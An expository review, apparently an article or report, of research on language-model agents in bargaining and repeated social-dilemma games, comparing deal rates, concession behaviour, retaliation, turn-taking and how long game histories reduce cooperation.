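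The extra turns could also be profitable. GPT-5.2 kept 64.8% of the gain when it sold to GPT-5 mini, while GPT-5 mini kept 47.7% when it sold to GPT-5.2. As the seller, GPT-5.2 held out 0.43 turns longer and made an average profit of $931, compared with $680 for GPT-5 mini. All 480 negotiations ended in a deal, so the stronger seller got a better price without losing sales.

The rules help explain why holding out was safe. Both agents know the production cost, the retail price and the two possible levels of demand, so both can work out that a profitable deal exists. Neither can trade with anyone else. A manufacturer that receives a low offer therefore has good reason to make another proposal. In most real negotiations, it would also have to consider that the buyer might be unable to pay more.

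Results also vary a lot within each tier. In one analysis, capability explains less than 5% of the variation in efficiency between individual negotiations. The experiment's design explains only about 7% of that variation, and capability accounts for 66% of the explained part. Gemini 2.5 Flash captured 98.7% of the possible gain before discounting, about as much as the flagship models.

### How quickly a seller gives ground

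Bergemann and colleagues provide a harder test of deadlock, because their agents do not know whether a worthwhile deal exists. The table shows the share of the surplus each model won in completed deals, and how often it reached agreement when a deal could benefit both sides. DeepSeek-V3's two deal rates are calculated from its share and its overall score.

| Model | Share as buyer | Deal rate as buyer | Share as seller | Deal rate as seller |
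|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 77.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 72.6% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | about 94% | 49.6% | about 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 57.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 57.6% | 94.9% |

Buyers that won a larger share also closed deals at a higher rate, apart from a near tie between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1. This pattern does not hold among sellers. Gemini 2.5 Pro won a large share and closed the fewest deals, while o3 won an even larger share and closed the most. Each deal rate covers 2,000 negotiations, so the four-point gap between these two sellers is unlikely to be due to chance.

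A possible explanation is the concession rate, which measures how much of its remaining surplus an agent gives up from one offer to the next. For a seller,

concession rate = (current offer − next offer) ÷ (current offer − fallback value)

A seller with a fallback of $10 that lowers its price from $20 to $15 has given up half of what it could still gain, so its concession rate is 0.5. A seller that concedes slowly keeps its price high for longer and earns more from a buyer who can pay, but a buyer with a smaller budget may leave, or the turns may run out, before the price becomes affordable.

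Gemini 2.5 Pro had a concession rate of 0.43 as a seller. The rate for o3 was 0.55, the highest of the five, but o3 also opened at about three times its fallback value, while the other sellers opened at about twice theirs. If both models had a fallback of $10 and conceded at a steady rate, their offers would be roughly:

| Offer | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| First | $30.40 | $20.00 |
| Second | $19.18 | $15.70 |
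| Third | $14.13 | $13.25 |
| Fourth | $11.86 | $11.85 |

In this simplified example, o3 starts $10 higher but reaches the same price by the fourth offer. It can charge more to a buyer who accepts early and still sell to one with a small budget. Bergemann and colleagues call this price discrimination, because the seller finds out what each buyer will pay by lowering its price in steps.

Gemini 2.5 Pro took a slower approach and closed fewer deals than GPT-4.1, but it won a much larger share of each. Its overall score, the share multiplied by the deal rate, was 66.6%, compared with 54.9% for GPT-4.1. Gemini's deal rate could have fallen to about 76% before GPT-4.1 scored higher.

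Fast concessions don't guarantee a deal either. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest concession rate, 0.67, but it won the smallest share and closed the fewest deals. Its negotiations were also the shortest, averaging 5.72 turns, and it walked away more often. An agent can apparently concede too much and also give up too soon.

The evidence that the concession rate causes lost deals is limited. The researchers compared only five models, which differ in many other ways. They also calculated the rate only from completed deals, so it leaves out negotiations where slow concessions might have driven the other side away.

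#### Training a seller to hold out

Bergemann and colleagues ran a more direct test by changing how two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, bargain. They first trained the models to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 negotiating with itself. The models learned to hold out for better terms, and as a result they closed fewer deals in most conditions.

The largest drop was for Qwen3-14B as a seller, whose deal rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 97.3% to 49.3% after training. Before training, it won 39.4% of the surplus in each deal, so it needed about 78% afterwards to make up for the lost sales. The trained sellers won between 51% and 68%, depending on the item's price, so holding out left this model worse off.

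Qwen3-8B did much better with the same training. Its share as a seller against GPT-4.1 rose from 32.5% to 60.6%, while its deal rate fell by only 9.8 percentage points, so it gained overall. As a buyer, it won a larger share and closed more deals. Its deal rate as a buyer against GPT-4.1 had been only 53.5% before training, so learning to negotiate coherently probably mattered more than learning to be selective.

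In the second stage, the models practised against GPT-4.1 and received a reward that depended partly on their share of the surplus. A failed negotiation earned nothing for this part of the reward. Qwen3-14B's deal rate as a seller recovered to 99.0%, but its share fell back to 40.2%, almost exactly its starting level. A loss-making deal also earned nothing, so the models had no incentive to walk away rather than accept one. After this stage, Qwen3-8B sellers facing o3-mini made a deal in 6.5% of cases where no worthwhile deal existed, up from 4.0% before any training.

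This training changes a model's weights, so it isn't evidence about learning from history. But as in the balloon experiment, the same model closes fewer deals after learning to hold out.

### More reasoning does not reliably help

The evidence that longer reasoning makes a model a better negotiator is weak. Liang and Xu ran GPT-5.2 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. More effort led to faster agreements, but it made no clear difference to the deal rate, the undiscounted gain or how the parties divided it. Zhang and colleagues found that larger reasoning budgets did not reliably improve results.

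*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) compares model size and reasoning effort in the Bargaining Table, a game where two players must divide items without discussing them first. The larger open model, GPT-oss-120B, did substantially better than GPT-oss-20B for itself and for both players together. A higher reasoning level did not improve either result.

These findings are compatible with a large benefit from having some reasoning rather than none. In the group negotiations of Sarker and colleagues, switching on reasoning made GPT-5.4 Mini far less likely to accept a bad deal, but it also reached slightly fewer agreements. Checking whether a contract loses money takes only a short calculation, so a model that already does it gains little from doing it at greater length. Working out how far the other side can concede, however, may require information that is not in the prompt.

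### Why some tests find no advantage

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, concluded the opposite, that better models do not negotiate better. They had models negotiate the sale of a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000. Human negotiators in an earlier experiment typically settled at $230,000, halfway between the two limits. The median price was $225,000 for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini, and $226,300 for o4-mini. GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest GPT-4.1 model, came closest to the human result, with a median of $228,500.

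The range of models is too narrow to support such a general conclusion. All four are small OpenAI models, with no large or flagship model for comparison. Each also negotiated only with a copy of itself, so a price of $225,000 is the best possible result for the buyer and the worst possible one for the seller. That price shows that the division was uneven, but not whether the model bargains well. Shah and colleagues published median prices but no deal rates, so their results also don't show whether any model was more prone to deadlock.

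The evidence that the models ignored their bargaining position is more convincing. The researchers changed the story so that, for example, the seller was in great demand or desperate to sell. With details about the house in the prompt, o4-mini's median price was lower when the seller was in a strong position ($226,300) than when it was in a weak one ($235,000). GPT-4o mini settled at $225,000 in all six versions. The prompt may be part of the reason, since the published instructions give buyers the same target price of $225,000 in strong and weak positions.

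The models in Liang and Xu's study did respond to their bargaining position, though less than theory predicts. When delay was much more costly for the retailer than for the manufacturer, the retailer got 40.2% of the gain, compared with about 13% in theory. When delay was much more costly for the manufacturer, the retailer got 70.9%, compared with about 91% in theory. These agents had exact numbers for the cost of waiting, while those in Shah and colleagues' study had to infer their strength from a story. The two studies also used mostly different models, so it isn't clear which difference mattered more.

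#### The opponent can reverse the ranking

A model's results against a copy of itself can be a very poor guide to its results against other models. When Qwen3-Max negotiated with itself, the buyer took 91.4% of the gain, which could mean that it is an excellent buyer or a very weak seller. Liang and Xu therefore had the three flagship models negotiate with one another, and Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% of the gain when it sold to the other two. Gemini 3 Pro divided the gain almost evenly with itself, but against the other flagships it took 66.7% as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller, and neither of the other two took as much when selling.

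All 1,440 of these negotiations ended in agreement. The models belong to the same tier, so their tier predicts that they will reach a deal but not which one will get better terms. Liang and Xu contrast this with Project Deal, a demonstration by the AI company Anthropic in which its Claude models traded employees' belongings. The more capable agents there sold at higher prices and bought at lower ones. But Project Deal compared models from only one company, and a stronger model's advantage may not hold against a rival company's model with different bargaining habits.

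How researchers score a negotiation also matters. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) includes a bargaining game in which players divide books, hats and basketballs. It ranks the agents with a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates strength from who beats whom. In such a ranking, a narrow win can count as much as a large one. If the players fail to agree, both get zero, which looks like a draw even if both have lost a valuable deal.

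The tests therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. In most of them, stronger models create more value and reach deals at least as often. Their share of that value depends more on the opponent, and their deal rate depends on whether they concede in time. The newest models in the supply-chain study, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025, so the results may not hold for the much more capable models of late 2026.

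### Knowing what the other side wants

An agent can learn its partner's priorities from a record of earlier rounds. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested what happens when an agent has this knowledge from the start. Their main experiments used Qwen3-235B for both sides, so they don't compare stronger and weaker models.

A buyer and a seller negotiate ten terms of a car purchase, including the price, delivery time, colour and warranty. They have different priorities, so each can concede a term it cares less about in return for one it values more. In some versions, one or both agents receive a ranked list of the other's priorities. The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each version and scored each agent's result from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (its ideal contract).

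| Who knows the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Giving the seller more information helped the buyer and hurt the seller, but the scores appear to cover only completed deals. If failed negotiations count as zero, the information barely changes the buyer's average, from about 0.57 to 0.56, and lowers the seller's by about a fifth, from 0.39 to 0.31.

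The agents had understood the information. By the middle of the negotiation, most of the seller priorities that informed buyers mentioned in their reasoning traces were correct. Informed sellers also used what they knew, but mainly to give buyers what they wanted. When the two sides preferred different options for terms such as the interior or the warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers that conceded on the car's model or interior did not get a noticeably higher price in return.

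Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents, before every offer, to name something they would give up and something they wanted in exchange. This did not make agreements more efficient. When both agents knew each other's priorities, the share of negotiations without a deal rose from 13% to 20%. In one example, each side proposed a sensible exchange, but the two proposals were incompatible.

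The differences in deal rates are uncertain. With 100 negotiations per version, a rise in failures from 13% to 22% could plausibly be due to chance. The version in which neither agent had extra information appears in both experiments, and 13% of its negotiations failed in one but only 5% in the other. The finding that information did not help the seller is better supported, because the researchers replicated their experiments with DeepSeek-R1.

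This problem could also affect agents that learn from history. A seller that remembers five earlier rounds may know exactly what its partner values and still use that knowledge to make concessions without asking for anything back. However, a record of earlier rounds also shows which offers the partner accepted and whether it responded to a concession with one of its own, which a list of preferences does not.

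## Retaliation and failed turn-taking in repeated two-choice games

A record of earlier rounds can show an agent whether its partner returned a favour or took advantage of it. These responses are hard to isolate in a negotiation over ten contract terms, so researchers often use games in which two players choose simultaneously between two options each. Each round then adds only two choices and two payoffs to the record.

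### The two games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the player choosing the row, and the second is the partner's.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| Player defects | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

A player gets more by defecting whatever the partner does (10 instead of 8 if the partner cooperates, 5 instead of 0 if the partner defects). But each player gets 5 if both defect and 8 if both cooperate, which makes the game a social dilemma.

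The Battle of the Sexes is named after a story about a couple planning an evening out. One prefers football and the other ballet, but neither enjoys going alone.

| | Partner picks football | Partner picks ballet |
|---|---|---|
| Player picks football | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| Player picks ballet | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

In this game, the players only have to pick the same option, but each prefers a different one. If they play repeatedly, they can alternate between the two. Over ten rounds, each player then gets 10 points five times and 7 points five times, or 85 in total. Human players often settle into this pattern.

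### When another round makes cooperation pay

In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish player should defect. Repetition can change this, because a partner who sees past moves can punish a defection. The harshest rule, called grim trigger, is to cooperate until the partner defects and then defect for good.

Take the payoffs that researchers have used in many tournaments: 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. After every round there is a chance δ that another follows. Against a partner who plays grim trigger, the expected totals are

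cooperating throughout = 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − δ)

defecting from now on = 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ ÷ (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if the probability of another round, δ, is at least (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5. Defecting gains 2 points now but loses 2 points to punishment in each later round. At δ = 0.5, a player can expect one more round on average, so the gain and the loss cancel out. At δ = 0.9, a player can expect nine more rounds, so the expected loss is 18 points.

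Milder punishment deters defection less. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, so a player can defect once, accept one round of punishment and return to cooperation. The player earns 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, which is unprofitable only if δ is at least two-thirds.

But harsh punishment lowers both players' scores when one defects by mistake. Suppose two grim-trigger players use the payoffs in the first table, and one accidentally defects in the first of ten rounds. The partner retaliates in the second round, and both defect from the third. Each finishes with 50 points instead of 80. This is a deadlock because both would have scored higher if the partner had forgiven the mistake.

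A known last round undermines the argument for cooperating. If both players know that round ten is the last, neither can punish the other for defecting in it, so both defect. Cooperating in round nine then cannot earn cooperation in round ten, so both defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This holds only if both players are selfish, reason this far ahead and expect the same of each other.

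### GPT-4 after a single defection

*Playing repeated games with large language models*, by Akata, Schulz and colleagues, tested both games with GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The first version appeared in 2023 and the journal version in 2025, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

The prompt gave the payoffs and the number of rounds, which was ten. Before each new round, the software added a sentence for each earlier round, giving both players' choices and points. The options were labeled with neutral letters such as J and F, and the model could answer only with a single letter, so it could not reason in writing.

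In a broader set of 1,224 games, GPT-4 had the best overall score of the five models. It got 87% of the maximum score in Prisoner's Dilemma-type games and 80% in the group that includes the Battle of the Sexes.

The researchers also paired the models with simple scripts. One script defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 began by cooperating, then defected in every remaining round. Its results in several ten-round games were:

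| Partner | Rounds in which GPT-4 defected | GPT-4's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script that always cooperates | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Another copy of GPT-4 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Script that defects once | 9 | 90 | 10 |
| text-davinci-003 | 8 | 83 | 23 |
| Script that always defects | 9 | 45 | 55 |

Akata and colleagues write that GPT-4 mostly defects, but it never defected against a partner that always cooperated. Its retaliation was also less rigid against Claude 2, since its score of 43 points in that game is possible only if it cooperated at least once after Claude 2 had defected.

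Because this script never retaliates, GPT-4 gained by refusing to forgive it, earning 90 points instead of the 72 it would have earned by cooperating throughout. The partner lost more than GPT-4 gained, so the two players' combined total was 100 instead of 154. The test therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4 would forgive a partner when forgiving was in its own interest.

GPT-4 also seemed able to use information about the other player. When the researchers told it that this player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds, which is the most profitable reply. Game theory also predicts constant defection in a game with a known end. But GPT-4 probably did not reason backwards from the last round, since it normally opened with cooperation. It also didn't change its behaviour in the last round, or when the researchers varied the chance that the game would continue.

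Changing the wording made little difference. The researchers reordered and renamed the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, and added cover stories. Across the variations of labels and units, mutual cooperation with the script stayed at or below 10% in all but two cases, both with coins.

Adding one sentence to the prompt saying that the other player could make mistakes was more effective, and GPT-4 started cooperating again. If GPT-4 defected only in round two, for example, both players would finish with 74 points. GPT-4 would score 16 points less than with permanent retaliation, and its partner would score 64 more.

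### A partner that takes turns

In the Battle of the Sexes, Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a script that alternated between the two options, starting with GPT-4's preferred one. GPT-4 chose its preferred option in all ten rounds, so the players matched in only five. GPT-4 scored 50 points and the script 35, but each would have scored 85 if GPT-4 had alternated in step with the script. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4's inflexibility lowered both players' scores.

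GPT-4 could recognise the pattern. When asked to predict the script's next choice, it was right from the fifth round on, or from the third when it saw the same record as an outside observer. Similarly, the informed car sellers in Cosentino and colleagues' study knew what the buyer wanted but did not use that knowledge to get a better deal.

The researchers therefore had GPT-4 predict its partner's choice before making its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought. GPT-4 began to alternate in the fifth round, and matches rose from five to eight. According to the payoff table, this would raise its score from 50 to 71.

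The remedy worked in only one of the two roles. When GPT-4 was the player who preferred ballet, it matched the alternating script in 50% of rounds without the extra step and 30% with it. GPT-4 may have expected its partner to repeat its last choice, which is always wrong when the partner alternates. Each percentage seems to come from a single ten-round game, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

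Better evidence comes from a test in which 195 people played both games for ten rounds each, one group against ordinary GPT-4 and the other against the version that predicted first. In the Battle of the Sexes, people matched the predicting version more often and scored higher (estimated effect 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.15). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but the estimated effect on scores was only 0.10 (95% confidence interval −0.31 to 0.51). People were also more likely to think the predicting version was human.

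Many later models reason before they answer, which may have a similar effect to asking for a prediction. GPT-4's failure to alternate in 2023 is therefore weak evidence about current models.

### A hundred rounds with a short memory

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and repeated each game 100 times. To check whether the models understood the prompt, they first asked them about the rules, past moves and current scores. Llama 2 had trouble adding up the points, so the researchers put the running totals in the prompt. With the final prompt, the models answered most types of question correctly at least 80% of the time.

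To decide how much history to show, the researchers then had the models play a partner that always defected. When shown the full record, Llama 2 turned to defection after five to ten rounds, as it should, but it gradually started cooperating again and always cooperated after round 50. When shown only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. The length of the record made no difference to Llama 3 or GPT-3.5.

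Llama 2 gained nothing by returning to cooperation, though the return can look like forgiveness. Fontana and colleagues suggest that the model had a bias towards positive words such as "cooperate" and struggled to extract useful information from long prompts. A ten-round game would have ended before this problem appeared.

The main experiment used the ten-round memory and partners that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were forgiving and seldom retaliated when the partner defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3 almost always cooperated with a partner that always did, but otherwise cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds. Of the standard strategies, grim trigger best described Llama 3's play.

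These partners ignored what the model did, so cooperating could not lead them to cooperate, and defecting in every round would have earned the most points. Llama 3 therefore came closer than the others to the goal in its prompt, to get as many points as possible in the long run. As with GPT-4 and the script that defects once, the experiment measured whether a model was inclined to forgive when forgiving never earned it more points.

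### A tournament with growing score margins

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) entered language models in a tournament against 240 established strategies, using partners that reacted to the models' moves. The tournament was modelled on the one political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in 1980, which tit-for-tat won. Games either lasted 50 rounds, which both players knew, or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. The resulting 95% chance of continuing was well above the thresholds for sustaining cooperation with either grim trigger or tit-for-tat.

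The models performed about as well as the best classical strategies or better, and their wins and score margins grew over the course of the game. This growth is weak evidence that they learned from the record, because both measures are running totals and would also grow for a player with a constant advantage in every round. The wins grew almost in a straight line, whereas a player that kept improving should pull ahead faster over time. Wins grew more slowly against strategies that adapted to the models.

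The margin between the players' scores is also a poor measure of success in this game. With the tournament's payoffs, two players who cooperate for 50 rounds earn 150 points each, so the margin is zero. A player who always defects against grim trigger earns only 54 points but beats its partner by 5.

Singh and colleagues also tested how quickly players adapted when their partner switched strategy mid-game. In their results table, the models took 3.7 rounds and people took 5.4, but in their introduction they describe the models as slower. Only ten people took part, and the paper does not name the models tested. The tournament shows that some language models can compete with classical strategies, but it does not show how quickly any particular model learns.

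### Why the results differ

The three experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect forgiveness:

| | Akata and colleagues | Fontana and colleagues | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models | Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 | Not named |
| Partners | Each other, simple scripts and people | Random players | 240 strategies, each other and people |
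| Length | 10 rounds, announced | 100 rounds | 50 rounds, or a 5% chance of ending each time |
| Record | All earlier rounds | Last 10 rounds | All earlier rounds |

The prompts also differ. Singh and colleagues told the model it was playing an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model trained on text about tit-for-tat could recognise the situation and imitate a well-known strategy. Akata and colleagues used neutral letters, which make this harder.

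The same 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model behaved differently in two of the studies, which shows how much the set-up matters. In the 2023 experiment, it cooperated in all ten rounds with a script that always defected, and it scored zero. In the study by Fontana and colleagues, it switched to defecting against such a partner within ten rounds.

The earlier result may have little to do with cooperation, because Llama 2 also chose the same letter throughout the Battle of the Sexes, in both roles, and may just have been repeating one option. Akata and colleagues left several smaller models out of their main experiments because these nearly always picked the first option listed. Fontana and colleagues asked the model about the rules and the record before the game, which makes this kind of mistake easier to detect.

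### Repetition compared with reputation, mediators and contracts

The behaviour of more recent models also depends heavily on how the game is set up. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and the small open model Qwen3-30B. Each model had to maximise its own points, and the models played one another in every combination.

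The researchers used four social dilemmas. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, there was a pricing game in which two sellers are tempted to undercut each other, an investment game that depends on trust, and a game in which three players contribute to a common fund. They compared a single round with four ways of supporting cooperation:

- With repetition, the same players meet again and see the last three rounds.
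- With reputation, players change partners after every round and see the new partner's recent record. In one version, they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- With mediation, players can let a third party choose for them. It might cooperate for both if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone.
- With a contract, players agree on payments that depend on what they do.

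The payoffs in this Prisoner's Dilemma are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the threshold for grim trigger to sustain cooperation is again a 0.5 chance of another round. The models played as if that chance were 80%. The games actually ran for 15 rounds, with later rounds given less weight, which avoids the noise from games that happen to end early.

A contract can remove the dilemma. Suppose a player who defects against a cooperator has to pay the cooperator 2 points. The defector then ends up with 1 point instead of 3, and the cooperator with 2 instead of 0. Cooperating is now better whatever the partner does. In the experiment, the models proposed the contracts or mediators themselves and voted on which to use.

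Tewolde and colleagues prove that a version of each mechanism can sustain cooperation among selfish players, provided that another round is likely enough in the case of repetition and reputation. The proof does not show that players will cooperate, because everyone defecting also remains an equilibrium. The experiments produced very different results for mechanisms that can all work in theory:

| Arrangement | Average payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma (1 if all defect, 2 if all cooperate) | Share of the gain from full cooperation, all four games |
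|---|---|---|
| Single round | 1.10 | 7% |
| Repetition | 1.77 | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 1.41 | 32% |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 1.36 | 23% |
| Mediation | 1.83 | 70% |
| Contract | 1.84 | 80% |

In single-round games, every model except GPT-4o defected almost always, so a general tendency to cooperate does not fully explain their cooperation in repeated games. In their reasoning traces, the models mostly justified their choices by self-interest and the other player's expected behavior.

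Repetition produced 77% of the possible gain in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 89% in the investment game, but only about a third in the pricing and common-fund games. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of those last two games, before they had any reason to retaliate. With three players, punishing one defector without hurting the player who cooperated is also harder.

The poor results for reputation are more surprising because players had a record of their partners' behavior. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. Against a partner that had just defected, they defected 80% to 100% of the time. The record therefore helped the models identify players to punish more than it helped them build trust. Cooperation was slightly lower when the models had information about earlier partners, although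 in theory this information should help by showing whether a defection was a justified punishment.

A further simulation gradually replaced lower-scoring models in a population with higher-scoring ones. The share of the possible gain rose from 59% to 99% with repetition but fell from 7% to 2% in single rounds. The models themselves did not learn. The results show that people who choose models by score would favour cooperative ones if partners meet repeatedly, and would push out the remaining cooperators if partners meet only once. Each combination of models ran only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the ranking of individual models.

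With contracts and mediators, the game's software carries out whatever the players have agreed, an advantage that many real agents would lack. Repetition doesn't need this enforcement, only a partner that remembers earlier rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, repetition worked about equally well whether players saw two, three or four earlier rounds, and whether the chance of another round was 70%, 80% or 90%. The similar results across these chances fit the theory, since all three are above its 50% threshold. However, much longer histories can reduce cooperation.

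## When a longer record reduces cooperation in social dilemmas

Liu and colleagues gave agents records of up to 80 rounds in four social dilemmas and found that cooperation often collapsed when the record was long, an effect they call the memory curse.

In a 2021 experiment cited by Liu and colleagues, human players with a very long memory also cooperated less. In theory, a longer record should do no harm, because a player can always ignore the older part, but people do not always manage this.

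### Four games with a long future

The researchers tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In each game, copies of the same model played one another:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 200 points if both cooperate and 100 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 300 and leaves the other with nothing.
- In the Public Goods Game, three players each keep one point or put it into a common fund. Every point in the fund pays 0.5 to each player, so all three get 1.5 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does.
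- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If the claims match, both get what they claimed. Otherwise both get the lower claim, plus 2 for the player who made it and minus 2 for the other. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.
- In the Trust Game, each player gets 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. One player can get 20 by defecting against a cooperator, but the other would get only 6 by doing so.

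The prompt asked agents to maximise their long-run total and told them that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another. That is far above the minimum at which grim trigger can sustain cooperation, which is 25% in the Traveler's Dilemma, 50% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods Game, and 62.5% in the Trust Game. Agents wrote out their reasoning before every choice. The researchers ran each combination of model, game and record length three times.

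The paper describes the games as 500 rounds long, which is hard to reconcile with the 99% chance of continuing after each round. If every round had a 1% chance of being the last, a game capped at 500 rounds would last about 99 rounds on average, and only one in 150 games would reach the cap. More than half would end before the agents had 80 earlier rounds to look at.

The games probably ran for a fixed 500 rounds rather than stopping at random. Seven models, four games, nine record lengths and three runs make 756 games. At 500 rounds each, that is 378,000 rounds, which matches the reported number of reasoning traces. One quoted trace is also from round 500. The 99% chance was therefore probably only stated in the prompt.

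The cooperation rate is an average over the whole game, so a low rate may reflect a single breakdown from which the agents never recovered. For example, two agents that cooperate for 50 rounds and then defect for the other 450 have a cooperation rate of only 10%.

### Cooperation rises and then falls

The table shows how often each model contributed in the Public Goods Game:

| Model | No record | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
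|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.6% | 74.9% | 60.1% | 50.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8.2% | 74.0% | 75.0% | 53.0% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 3.8% | 82.6% | 63.1% | 45.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.2% | 43.5% | 20.0% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 11.2% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 97.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.9% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0% | 75.4% | 23.1% | 4.0% |

Cooperation was also low without a record in the Trust Game, where no model exceeded 14.5%. This makes sense for a selfish player, because other players can't reward or punish a choice they don't remember. But the agents' choices depended on more than the moves they could see. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 2.7% of the time with no record and 100.0% of the time with a record of any length, including in the first round, when the record was still empty. The prompt told agents how many earlier rounds they could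 see, and that information alone apparently changed their first moves.

Of the 28 combinations of model and game, Liu and colleagues count 18 in which a longer record reduced cooperation and 10 in which cooperation stayed at 95% or above. The second group is defined a little loosely, because it leaves out the results with no record and includes Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the Trust Game, where cooperation fell to 90.2% at ten rounds.

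Half of the ten resistant combinations are in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where five of the seven models almost always cooperated. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate, however, fell from 92.1% with a two-round record to 84.9% with three rounds, 36.2% with five and 20.6% with 80. Most of the drop came between three and five rounds, so even a short record can reduce cooperation.

The 18 declines in cooperation differ greatly in how much they reduced the players' payoffs. Gemma-3-12B's cooperation in the Trust Game fell from 51.2% with two rounds of history to 9.5% with 80, and its average payoff fell from 8.59 to 5.19 points. In the same game, Mistral-7B's cooperation fell only from 37.8% to 34.8%. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's cooperation in the Traveler's Dilemma fell from 88.9% to 8.0%, but its average payoff fell only from 4.85 to 3.97. The agents had probably settled on claiming 4 points each instead of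 5, which counts as no cooperation.

Model size does not predict whether cooperation holds up as the record grows. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model by total parameters, resisted the decline only in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and its cooperation in the Trust Game fell from 92.7% to 7.3%. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much smaller model built for programming, resisted in three of the four games, as did Llama-3.3-70B. Cooperation declined in all four games for Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B.

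Three runs per combination is also very few when the same game can end in either cooperation or defection. With a 40-round record, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34.2% cooperation in the Traveler's Dilemma with a standard deviation of 46.6 percentage points, so the individual runs must have differed widely. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate in the Public Goods Game with 80 rounds is 5.2% in the main results and 21.2% in a later comparison. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but the large declines that appear in several games are still convincing.

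### How a defection could fill the record

Liu and colleagues propose the following explanation:

1. One agent defects, perhaps by chance, since a model's choices are partly random.
2. Its partner retaliates, and the two continue to punish each other.
3. The defections stay in the prompt. With a two-round record, two rounds of mutual cooperation would clear them away, but with an 80-round record it would take 80.
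4. Language models tend to continue patterns in their prompts. A record full of defections makes another defection more likely, and that defection then joins the record.

The first two steps resemble GPT-4's behavior in 2023, when it kept defecting after the other player defected once. The last two explain why the length of the record could matter, and suggest that a model could get stuck in defection without a deliberate strategy of retaliation.

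Gemma-3-12B's reasoning in the Trust Game fits this account. With a two-round record, an agent whose partner had just defected switched to cooperation to break the pattern. With an 80-round record, an agent in round 256 reasoned that the other player always defected and chose to keep defecting too.

GPT-OSS-20B got stuck in a different way in the Public Goods Game. With a 20-round record, one agent adopted a rule of contributing only after both other players had contributed together. If all three copies follow this rule, none will contribute first, and they stay deadlocked at 1 point each per round, although each would get 1.5 if they all contributed.

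Defecting against a partner that has defected 80 times makes some sense, because the partner will probably defect again, but the prompt implies so many future rounds that even an unlikely reconciliation is worth trying. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating once against a defector loses the agent 100 points, while restoring cooperation gains it 100 points in every later round. The agent should expect about 99 later rounds, so one attempt is worthwhile if it has a little over a 1% chance of working.

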